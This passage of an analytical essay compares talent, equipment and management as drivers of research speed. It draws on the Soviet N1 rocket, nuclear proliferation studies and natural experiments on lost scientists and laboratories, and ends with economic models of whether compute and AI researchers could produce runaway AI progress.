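The thirty engines resulted from a quarrel between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet designer of large rocket engines. Glushko wanted to use toxic propellants that could be stored at room temperature, while Korolev insisted on kerosene and liquid oxygen. Neither would give way, and a larger budget would not have reconciled them. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines and had little experience with rockets. Kuznetsov's engines were small, so the N1 needed thirty of them and an elaborate system to control them. That system contributed to the first two failures.

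A third designer, Vladimir Chelomei, had government backing for a separate project to fly cosmonauts around the Moon without landing, so the Soviet Union split a much smaller budget between two lunar programmes. The Manhattan Project also paid for rival methods, but Groves controlled them all and could feed the output of one plant into another. Each Soviet design belonged to a bureau chief with his own patrons, and only the top leadership could merge them.

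NASA had disputes too. Its centres argued for about a year over how to reach the Moon, but in 1962 NASA chose one method and all of them worked on it. In 1963, two NASA officials still estimated that the existing plan had only about a one-in-ten chance of landing on the Moon by the end of the decade. George Mueller, the new head of crewed spaceflight, responded by ordering that the first Saturn V fly with all its stages working, which saved several test flights. The Soviet N1 also flew with all its stages from the start, but without the ground firings that made this a reasonable risk for the Americans.

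A shortage of able engineers is a less convincing explanation. Kuznetsov prepared an improved engine for a fifth N1, but the government cancelled the rocket before it could fly. The American company Aerojet bought dozens of these engines in the 1990s, and they powered the Antares rocket from 2013, although the failure of one engine destroyed a rocket in 2014. The fourth N1 nearly completed its first-stage burn, so the rocket might have worked after a few more attempts despite the rivalries, though still years after Apollo 11.

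### Why later bomb programmes took longer

Jacques Hymans found in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that nuclear weapons programmes had become slower, even though the spread of knowledge should have made the weapons easier to build. He counted 17 states that made a dedicated attempt. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

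Hymans blames the slowdown on political leaders who interfered with their scientists. Lack of experience does not explain it, because most of the later states had run research reactors for years before they decided to build a bomb, whereas the first three nuclear powers were entering a new field. Hymans argues that leaders manage a project well when they give its scientists ample resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. Leaders are more likely to do this where rules and professional institutions limit their power. In what Hymans calls neo-patrimonial states, where rulers govern through personal favour and loyalty, scientists face arbitrary orders and political appointees.

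The Manhattan Project fits his description of good management. The army planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform but dropped the idea after leading physicists objected.

McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013), in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*, praised Hymans's book but raised serious objections. Matthew Fuhrmann noted that the Soviet Union had the second-fastest programme despite being a neo-patrimonial state. The United States had the fastest, yet it scores lower than Britain, France, Israel and South Africa on Hymans's index of government quality. Gaurav Kampani pointed out that Iraq's nuclear scientists made little progress from 1981 to 1987, even though Saddam Hussein largely left them alone. He gave more weight to Iraq's shortage of technical staff and its weak industry, and also blamed the programme's chief scientist for stopping researchers from talking to each other.

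Hymans replied that institutions create tendencies that individuals can overcome. In China, General Nie Rongzhen shielded the bomb scientists from Mao's campaigns. The Soviet leadership let ideologues ruin genetics but spared physics because it needed the bomb. These examples support Hymans's claim that interference does damage, but weaken his claim that the type of state predicts interference.

Hymans also corrected a misprint in the book. The correlation between the index of government quality and project length is −0.57, so the index statistically accounts for about a third of the variation. He does not rely heavily on the figure, because the index is crude.

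The averages are also fragile. The 17-year figure averages only three cases, South Africa (5 years), Pakistan (18) and North Korea (29). Outsiders stopped some of the projects counted as failures. American pressure ended South Korea's, the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's, and an Israeli air strike hit Syria's. Many of the most capable states had already built a bomb or chosen not to, so the later attempts came disproportionately from weaker states. Hymans himself told The Diplomat (2012) that export controls and inspections had had some effect in recent years. Bad management probably explains some of the slowdown, but nobody has measured how much.

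### Centrifuges built by small teams

If a small team can produce fissile material with ordinary tools, denying a country equipment will not stop it for long. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that this has been true for decades and concludes that nearly any state could build a basic 1960s-type gas centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled equipment.

The gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak. In a passage quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), Kemp estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would run on one diesel generator and might cost as little as $20 million, about 1% of what the Manhattan Project cost even before adjusting for inflation. American officials worried about such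 plants long before. A declassified report published in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) judged that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build.

Kemp studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Peter Jenkins, who reviewed the article, writes that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Many of them were rich industrial countries, so their success is weaker evidence of what a poor state could do.

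Foreign help could even slow a programme down. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge plans from the European company Urenco, and Pakistan dropped a simpler design of its own to use them. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, notes that the plans were incomplete and did not explain the designers' choices. He cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to develop, compared with an average of two for simple domestic designs. The stolen design did have an advantage, since each machine could enrich more uranium. Khan later sold the same technology to Iran and Libya, which found it even harder to use.

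Kemp and Hymans disagree about how worried other countries should be, but their explanations are compatible. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the remaining hard part is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He thinks internal institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that controls on technology can make such weaknesses worse. Export controls may therefore delay a badly run programme far more than a well-run one, since a competent team can make the parts it cannot import.

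### What the statistics can show

Political scientists have tested whether industrial capacity predicts which countries get the bomb. *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004) found that proliferation was strongly associated with economic development, and was also associated with military threats, the lack of a great power's protection and weak ties to the world economy. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) found that states were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they were above a certain level of industrial development or if they received sensitive help, such as bomb designs or enrichment technology. An earlier statistical model, in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (Meyer, 1984), gave more weight to political and military motives than to technical ability.

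These results fit the view that physical resources matter, but they are weak evidence about what determines the pace. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and three of them (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. The studies also don't separate deciding to seek a bomb from succeeding in building one. Industrial countries might do better because they have more factories, more engineers or better-run institutions, and all three tend to go together. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* that researchers have relied too much on broad measures of industry instead of checking which countries had plants that could make fissile material.

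Hymans's comparison bears more directly on pace because it includes only states that tried to build nuclear weapons. Montgomery's statistical tests also lend some support to Hymans's view of foreign help, as they suggest that such help can slow a programme down.

### A third input, or a change in how well the others work

Political commitment, unlike management, determines how much talent and material a project gets. Before September 1942, the United States could have acquired the Staten Island ore, but the bomb project did not yet have it. Commitment can be the binding constraint at that stage, because the decision itself takes almost no resources and makes the talent and material available. Once the government has made the decision, more enthusiasm from its leaders adds little and may lead to meddling.

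Management determines how much work a project gets from the talent and physical resources it already has. In the production function used earlier, it multiplies an input. Suppose talent and physical resources both start at 1 and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5. If political interference wastes half of the scientists' time, effective talent falls to ½ and output falls from 1 to 0.67. If the interference continues, doubling physical resources raises output only to 0.8. Doubling the number of scientists instead would bring output back to 1, but so would ending the interference.

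A badly managed project can therefore seem short of talent. The government may respond by recruiting abroad or buying designs, as Libya did, when the scientists it already has could do more if left alone. The reverse mistake is to blame management for a real shortage. Better managers could not have given Japan uranium, and Britain lacked the necessary factories despite having a good committee.

For these reasons, organisation is better understood as changing how much talent and physical resources a project gets and how well it uses them. It can still determine how fast a project moves, as it did in Washington in the summer of 1942. Individual managers are harder to separate from talent, because few people can run such a project. By the definition used for machinists and chemists, Groves and Nie count as talent, even though neither designed a bomb.

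## What sudden losses of scientists and laboratories show

In most case histories, talent and physical resources change at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Los Alamos gained staff in the autumn of 1944 and plutonium the following spring, while the German bomb programme lacked heavy water, theorists and official interest all at once. Comparisons of ordinary universities have the same problem, because good scientists attract money for equipment and good equipment attracts scientists. A department that publishes a lot usually has plenty of both.

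A natural experiment can separate the effects of scientists and laboratories. An event outside the participants' control removes one and leaves the other intact, and researchers compare the people it affected with similar people it didn't. Suppose two groups of departments each publish 100 papers a year. Bombs destroy some of the first group's laboratories and its output falls to 90, while the second group's rises to 105. If the first group would otherwise have grown as fast as the second, the destruction reduced its output by 15 papers a year rather than 10. Researchers can't observe how the first group would have done without the bombing, so they check whether the two groups' output followed similar trends beforehand.

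### Dismissals and bombing at German universities

In April 1933, 67 days after taking power, the Nazi government ordered universities and other public employers to dismiss their Jewish staff. It extended the order to Austria in 1938. By 1941, 93 of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities had lost their posts (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013, *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*). Some departments lost many people and others lost none. A few years later, Allied bombers wrecked some university buildings and missed others.

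In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used the dismissals and the bombing as two separate shocks to departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics. He measured a department's output by its scientists' publications in leading journals, and expressed the changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much output usually varied.

| Shock | Immediate fall in output | Did the fall last? |
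|---|---|---|
| Loss of 10% of scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Yes |
| Loss of 10% of buildings | 0.05 standard deviations | No |

Publication counts only roughly follow a bell curve. If they followed one exactly, a fall of 0.2 would take a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and a fall of 0.05 would take it to about the 48th.

Losing star scientists did much more damage than losing average ones. Waldinger attributes this to the stars' role in attracting other successful scientists. Moser and colleagues, citing his other work, report that the lasting decline came from departments hiring weaker scientists in later years, not from remaining colleagues becoming less productive.

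The loss of scientists had longer-lasting effects partly because universities could rebuild laboratories more easily than they could replace scientists of Nobel laureate calibre. In a race that lasts three or four years, the immediate effects matter more than those decades later. Losing scientists also did more immediate damage, about four times as much as losing the same percentage of buildings.

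That ratio is less exact than it looks. A count of destroyed buildings does not show how many instruments were inside them, and mathematicians need little equipment. Science also relied less on expensive machines in the 1940s than it does now. Many of the dismissed scientists carried on working abroad, so science as a whole lost less than their departments did. For a country in a race, this makes the loss worse, because its rivals may gain the people it drives out.

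### Fires and floods in modern laboratories

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied more recent losses and reached a less reassuring conclusion about equipment. They searched news archives and official records for fires, floods, technical failures and vandalism that damaged research laboratories. They excluded accidents that scientists seemed to have caused through carelessness, so that the damage would be bad luck, and those that killed or injured scientists, so that it would affect only equipment. After surveying scientists for missing details, they had 102 events between 1980 and 2012.

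These events damaged laboratories run by 244 senior scientists. Baruffaldi and Gaessler matched each one with a control, a scientist at another institution who worked in the same area, was at a similar career stage and had published about as much. The two groups' output followed the same path before the accidents. Afterwards the affected scientists published about 16% less than their controls, or 0.62 fewer papers a year from a starting level of just under four. Their output showed no sign of recovery even 20 years later, though only the earlier accidents can be tracked for that long.

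Several checks suggest that the loss of equipment caused the decline. Lab heads in the same departments whose laboratories escaped damage published as much as before. The affected scientists published about as many first-author papers as before, but about 18% fewer last-author papers. The first author is usually whoever did most of the work, and the last author is usually the head of the laboratory where it was done. If the scientists had simply been demoralised, their first-author papers should have fallen too.

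Accidents made lab heads more likely to stop publishing or move to a lower-ranked institution. But the decline remained when Baruffaldi and Gaessler excluded the lab heads who did so, and they found no sign that the accidents had damaged the scientists' reputations.

#### Generic and specialised equipment

The kind of equipment a laboratory lost mattered most. Generic equipment includes laboratory space and anything a supplier sells. Specialised equipment is equipment scientists have made or collected for their own research, such as a home-built instrument or a genetically altered strain of animals. In January 2002 a fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, caused an estimated $4 million of damage to two cancer research laboratories. One of the scientists said the worst loss was genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop.

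The table converts Baruffaldi and Gaessler's estimates into percentages. They weight each publication by how often researchers cite its journal, which makes the average fall slightly larger, at 18%.

| What the laboratory lost | Change in weighted publications | Distinguishable from chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (other laboratories in the department) | +8% | No |
| Less than $100,000 | −8% | No |
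| $100,000 to $1 million | −20% | Yes |
| $1 million to $10 million | −26% | Yes |
| $10 million or more | −21% | Only weakly |
| Generic equipment only | −6% | No |
| At least some specialised equipment | −24% | Yes |

Scientists who lost only generic equipment did worse for a couple of years and then mostly recovered. Bigger losses more often included specialised equipment, so the effects of the type and amount of damage are hard to separate completely. But about 35% of laboratories with at least $100,000 of damage had lost only generic equipment.

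A simple model explains why a scientist might never catch up. The scientist spends a share i of working time on building specialised equipment, K, and the rest on using it. Building requires generic equipment, G, which goes out of date at a rate θ. K therefore grows at a rate of i × G, and research output is

R = (1 − i) × A × K^β,

where A is how productive the topic still is and β is how much specialised equipment matters. After an accident the scientist has to go back to building, with older generic equipment than the first time and fewer working years left. Rebuilding everything is no longer worth the time, so output stays lower. For a small loss, the lasting proportional fall in output per unit of K destroyed is θβ/(θK + G). If equipment never went out of date and careers never ended, θ would be zero, and so would the lasting fall.

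In the model, a scientist with a large stock of equipment for an ageing topic may keep working on it even though another topic would be more productive, because switching means starting again. Losing the equipment removes that reason to stay. Consistent with this, heads of older laboratories tended to change topics and recover, while heads of newer laboratories kept their topics and did not recover. Heads of very old laboratories who had lost only equipment they could buy off the shelf even published more afterwards, presumably because the replacements were better. Baruffaldi and Gaessler warn that age alone may not explain the recovery, because heads of older laboratories may also have more money and contacts.

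Specialised equipment falls between talent and physical resources. A strain of flies is physical, but its value comes from years of skilled work, and money cannot buy a replacement. In the Manhattan Project, the nearest equivalent was the diffusion barrier at K-25 rather than the building that housed it. The 24% fall is therefore good evidence that scientists depend on their equipment, but much weaker evidence that a government could speed up their work by spending more on it.

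### Why departments recovered when individuals did not

The two studies seem to disagree about whether research recovers from physical damage. Baruffaldi and Gaessler point out that they followed individuals, while Waldinger measured whole departments. A department can recover by renovating and as its staff change.

Suppose a department has ten equally productive laboratories and a fire ruins two of them. If the two lab heads each publish 16% less from then on, the department's output falls by only 3.2%. When they retire and two newcomers with modern laboratories replace them, the department's output returns to its earlier level, although neither original scientist's output ever recovered.

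Their explanation also depends on the type of equipment. They found only a brief decline after the loss of generic equipment, which matches Waldinger's finding for bombed departments. This could plausibly reconcile the results, but nobody has shown that the bombs destroyed mainly generic equipment. German chemists presumably lost home-made apparatus and samples too, and a department-level average could hide lasting damage to their careers.

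Baruffaldi and Gaessler say they cannot compare the importance of equipment and people because they studied no losses of scientists. The average lab head in their study still produced 84% as much after an accident. If the lab head had left instead, the university would have lost all of that person's future work, and how much of it the university replaced would have depended on whom it could hire.

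### Émigré chemists and Soviet mathematicians

Dismissals and fires show the effects of losing scientists or laboratories. Migration provides evidence about what happens when scientists suddenly arrive, which is closer to what a government wants to know before recruiting them from abroad.

Of the 93 dismissed chemists, 26 later worked in the United States. *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (Moser and colleagues, NBER, 2014) covers the 166 categories of American patent in which any German or Austrian academic chemist patented between 1920 and 1970. The émigrés had worked in 60 of them. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose 31% more in those 60 than in the other 106, and the increase lasted into the 1950s.

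The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom anyway. To rule this out, Moser and colleagues also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, since the Nazis did not dismiss chemists based on the prospects of American industry. That raised the estimate to 71%. They think the first figure is too low because the émigrés often ended up in less promising fields. Britain had first pick of many émigrés, and antisemitism kept them out of some American jobs. Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish.

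The estimates range from 31% to 71%, and adjusting for each field's earlier growth lowered them most. Even 31% is a large increase for so few people. Only 13 of the 26 émigrés took out American patents, 157 between them, so most of the effect must have come through other inventors. The increase came from newcomers to these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 categories. The Americans already working in the fields did not become more productive.

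The arrival of Soviet mathematicians after 1990 had a very different effect. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, counted 1,051 who emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. They published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about seven for American mathematicians. Soviet and American mathematics had developed separately for decades and had different specialities, so the newcomers competed directly with some Americans and hardly at all with others.

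Borjas and Doran estimate that an American whose earlier work overlapped perfectly with Soviet specialities published 2.2 fewer papers over those years than one with no overlap, a difference of about a third of the average total. Real overlaps were smaller. At an overlap correlation of 0.6, near the top of the range among the most prolific Americans, the estimate implies a fall of about a fifth. The Soviet émigrés' papers roughly made up for this loss, but there is no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

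The most likely explanation is that there were more mathematicians than university posts. In 1991 about 12% of new American mathematics PhDs were unemployed. The head of Harvard's mathematics department and the university's president asked 54 foundations to help pay for Soviet mathematicians, and all of them refused. Young American mathematicians working on Soviet-style problems were the most likely to stop publishing. In chemistry, by contrast, the growth had come from people entering the field, and firms such as Kodak could give them laboratories. Extra talent seems to help much more when jobs and equipment are available.

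Counting papers may understate what the Soviet mathematicians contributed. If journals print a roughly fixed number of pages, the total cannot rise much, however good the new ideas are. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stumped by a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet the pattern is similar for the most heavily cited papers. Americans in the overlapping fields wrote fewer of them, and even those who worked with a Soviet émigré wrote no more of them than before.

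### Scientists cut off from foreign research

Scientists can also keep their posts and laboratories but lose access to other people's work. When the First World War began in 1914, journals from enemy countries arrived late and organisers cancelled international conferences. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home.

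Scientists probably cited fewer of the enemy's wartime papers because they didn't know about them, rather than because they refused to cite them, since citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall in the same way.

Some fields had depended much more than others on foreign work. American biochemists had relied on research from Germany and its allies, while American biologists had relied more on research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. The best foreign work mattered most. Output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the most cited 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%.

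The war could have caused some of this, for instance by drawing chemists into weapons work. Iaria and colleagues found similar results when they excluded chemists, and they used more than 6,500 obituaries to check that the affected scientists had not died in unusual numbers. Measured in papers rather than percentages, the output of the most productive scientists fell 5 to 15 times as much as that of less productive ones, partly because the most productive had more papers to lose.

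Talent and access to new research therefore seem to be complements, at least for the best scientists. A government can slow a rival's scientists by stopping the exchange of results, without removing any people or equipment, though its own scientists lose access too. But the affected scientists still kept about 70% of their output after losing touch with most new work on the other side.

### From papers and patents to a finishing date

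These studies all measure the flow of papers or patents under ordinary competition, but the outcome of a race depends on when one device is ready. The 16% fall after a laboratory accident could mean no delay or a long one, depending on whether the laboratory's work was on the critical path.

Academics can also switch to another problem. The lab heads who recovered best had changed topics, and a chemist who abandons one compound for another may publish just as many papers. Los Alamos did not have that option in the summer of 1944, because it needed implosion to make a plutonium bomb. A loss that academics can recover from by changing topics could therefore stop a project that needs one particular result.

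However, a crash programme can replace people and equipment faster than a university can, because officials like Conant and Groves can take them from other work. The Manhattan Project also had plenty of money and jobs for newcomers, which American mathematics lacked in the 1990s. The lasting effects Waldinger found may therefore overstate how much losing a few scientists would harm a well-supported project, unless those scientists were irreplaceable.

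The studies also don't cover physical resources on an industrial scale. Even if losing scientists does four times as much damage as losing buildings at a university, the ratio could be reversed at Oak Ridge.

The refugee physicists who worked on the Manhattan Project would be the most useful group to study for this purpose. Moser and colleagues chose chemists instead, because the physicists' work was often secret and rarely patented.

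## How far computing power can replace researchers in AI

The equipment destroyed by fires and bombs had helped scientists but could not do their jobs. In AI research, the main equipment is computer chips, and the same chips can run AI models that do part of the researchers' work. A company's compute, meaning the computing power it uses to train models, run them and test ideas, is therefore a physical resource that also supplies labour.

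### What AI companies use compute for

Researchers use compute for experiments. To test whether a change helps, they usually train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare the results. Once they settle on a design, their company does a final training run to produce the model it will release. Running the finished model, which is called inference, also takes compute. Much of this inference serves customers, but some runs agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps. These agents write code and run experiments for the company's own researchers.

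A final training run is most like the plants at Oak Ridge, because it consumes a huge amount of a physical resource after the main design decisions have been made. Experimental compute is more like the first plutonium samples at Los Alamos, because researchers cannot test their ideas without it. Inference for research agents resembles labour, because more chips can run more copies of an agent. That labour counts as talent only if the agents can do what most trained researchers could not.

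*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, broadly defined as any training that did not directly shape a public product. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, so the current share may still be small.

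### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the way companies respond to prices. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace workers with compute should buy much more compute per worker. A company that cannot will keep the ratio about the same. For a company that minimises its costs, this gives

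ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage, r is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity.

They applied the formula to 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, and estimated an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, companies use about six times as much compute per worker when wages double relative to the price of compute, so compute and workers are good substitutes.

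That version treats a unit of compute as equally useful in every year. But a test that was informative for a small model in 2018 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford. They calculated this by dividing its research compute by the compute in its training runs, T, with an allowance for how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. The formula becomes

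ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant.

This time the estimate was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

The results differ because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of compute halves but the largest models need eight times as much of it, a full-scale experiment costs four times as much as before. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. They were replacing workers with compute if the relevant price is that of compute itself, but if it is the cost of an experiment, they were paying more for something that workers could not replace.

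Both estimates rest on a weak assumption about research compute, for which Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures. A press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, so they assumed the same ratio for every company in every year. The estimates would not change if the true ratio was different but constant, but both could be wrong if it changed over time. The second estimate is more vulnerable because the assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments at the same level every year, which makes it hard to learn how companies trade off experiments against workers.

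Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in the same year imply that the company used nine times as much compute on experiments as on final training, a ratio 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu used. The two sources probably define research differently, but the gap shows how uncertain this input is. The headcounts are also rough because they include sales and operations staff.

Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the formula should not have changed the answer. That is a good reason to doubt the estimate of 2.58, but it doesn't mean zero is correct. The true elasticity could easily lie between the two, and the data are not enough to tell whether it is above or below one.

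The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, published the best-known survey of AI researchers on this question in 2023. The more than 400 respondents tended to credit talent more than compute for their successful projects, and more of them would have spent extra money on hiring than on compute. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, because few respondents worked on the largest models and no AI agent could do a researcher's job at the time.

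### Inventions that were cheap to make but need scale to pay off

Records of past inventions show more directly how much compute researchers needed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) traced 36 improvements that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, used in training. For each improvement, it added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments.

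About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2. About half would also have been possible on eight H100s, a common type of AI chip. Nine needed almost no calculation because they were more efficient ways of doing mathematically identical work, although some had to be tried on many chips at once.

However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3, so the cost of the experiments roughly doubled each year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, still far fewer than companies used for their largest training runs in 2025.

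Barnett's totals are lower than the compute the research used, because papers rarely report failed experiments and researchers often test an idea at larger scale only in later work. But researchers with less compute might have designed experiments that needed less of it. He also counts every innovation equally, although some mattered far more than others.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, studied how much compute each improvement saved. By an earlier estimate, better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main innovations, and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold saving. When they added other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total was still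 less than 100-fold.

They then trained models of different sizes and found that the most important improvement became more valuable with scale. This was the switch from the LSTM, an older design for processing text, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

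| Change | Estimated saving in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The two changes in the table that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms so that multiplied gains can be added. But the figures come from a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and a small error in estimating how the LSTM improves with size would greatly change the result. In an earlier version of the paper, the total was 6,930-fold, about twice as large.

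Inventing the transformer took little compute, according to Barnett's data. Its inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips, which together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. A few talented people could invent it with that equipment, but only companies with enormous amounts of compute could get the 352-fold saving. Turing's method for breaking Enigma similarly needed many machines before it could produce much intelligence. More compute makes a good idea more valuable, as one would expect if compute and ideas are complements.

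Researchers may also overlook a good idea if they test it only at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an improvement may show a clear benefit only in a large experiment. To the extent that this happens, it supports the version of Whitfill and Wu's model that counts near-frontier experiments.

Methods could still improve if compute stopped growing. A company still using LSTMs at 2023 scale could make the whole 352-fold saving without adding chips. It would lose only the further gains from scaling up afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If it stopped, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well on a fixed number of chips.

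### When AI does the research

The elasticity matters most if AI systems can do the research themselves. Better methods would then allow the same chips to run more AI researchers, who would find still better methods. Whitfill and Wu asked when this would produce runaway progress, meaning that methods improve at an ever faster rate although the company has no more chips or human staff than before. In their model,

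rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F^λ.

Here A is the quality of the company's methods, and F is its research effort, which combines compute and labour with elasticity of substitution σ. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement. It is below one if ideas get harder to find in proportion to what researchers already know. The exponent λ is at most one, because people or agents working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. θ is a constant.

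When AI can fully replace human researchers, the supply of labour grows with A. The effect on research effort depends on the elasticity. The table includes a made-up example with φ = 0.5, λ = 0.7 and a compute weight of γ = 0.5.

| Elasticity | Research effort as AI labour grows | Condition for runaway progress | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Grows in proportion to AI labour | φ + λ > 1 | 1.2, so progress runs away |
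| Exactly 1 | Grows more slowly than AI labour | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.85, so it does not |
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | φ > 1 | 0.5, so it does not |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because if φ were above one, a fixed staff of human researchers could have produced runaway progress without help from AI. Runaway progress is therefore possible if their estimate of 2.58 is right, and very unlikely if their estimate of zero is right.

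An elasticity below one would still allow a temporary burst of progress until research effort reached its ceiling. At an elasticity of about 0.67, the ceiling is a fourfold increase, which would be a very large change at a leading company even if it were not self-reinforcing.

Better methods would not relieve a shortage of near-frontier experiments, because they improve both the frontier model and the models used in experiments. With the same chips, the company could run no more tests at the new frontier than it could at the old one.

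### Two models from autumn 2026

Two economic models published in autumn 2026 use recent data to ask whether AI research is close to runaway progress.

Cunningham and colleagues follow a loop in which more capable AI increases research effort, more effort improves the methods, and better methods make AI more capable. Progress accelerates on its own if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

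- The first is how much the efficiency of the methods grows for each 1% increase in research effort. They estimate it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- The second is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable. Nobody has measured this directly.
- The third is how much capability grows when the methods improve. They estimate it at 6.5, using an index by Epoch AI that combines results from many tests.

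The product exceeds one only if the second number is above 0.15, meaning that each extra point on Epoch AI's index raises research effort by more than about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough comparison using a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that its AI had made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was probably small, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gain, and that the effect on research as a whole is smaller still because labour is only one of its inputs. However, the effect of each point may be growing, so the average could understate the latest figure.

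The comparison also depends on how fast methods are improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so even the 9% would be enough.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to models in which enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's own model divides research into many tasks that all have to be done. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest.

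Runaway progress then requires AI to become both more capable, so that it can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient, so that the same chips produce more work on the tasks it can already do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

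Tadepalli calculates a return for each kind of improvement, and both returns must exceed one. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. He ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both returns exceeded one in 49% of them. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of runaway progress. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which is a more reliable result.

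| Possible limit | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour | Could limit progress if AI helps with only part of research | Too many human-only tasks remain in about 15% of simulations |
| Running AI researchers | Could limit progress, but no spending data exist | The likeliest limit, because efficiency improves too slowly |
| Experiments | Could limit progress, with no estimate of how much | Left out |
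| Training compute | Could limit progress, and the calculation holds it fixed | Left out |

Neither model shows which of the four limits would be reached first. Cunningham and colleagues include all four but can't measure them separately, while Tadepalli measures two and leaves out the others. His result that efficiency is the likely limit applies only to the supply of AI labour.

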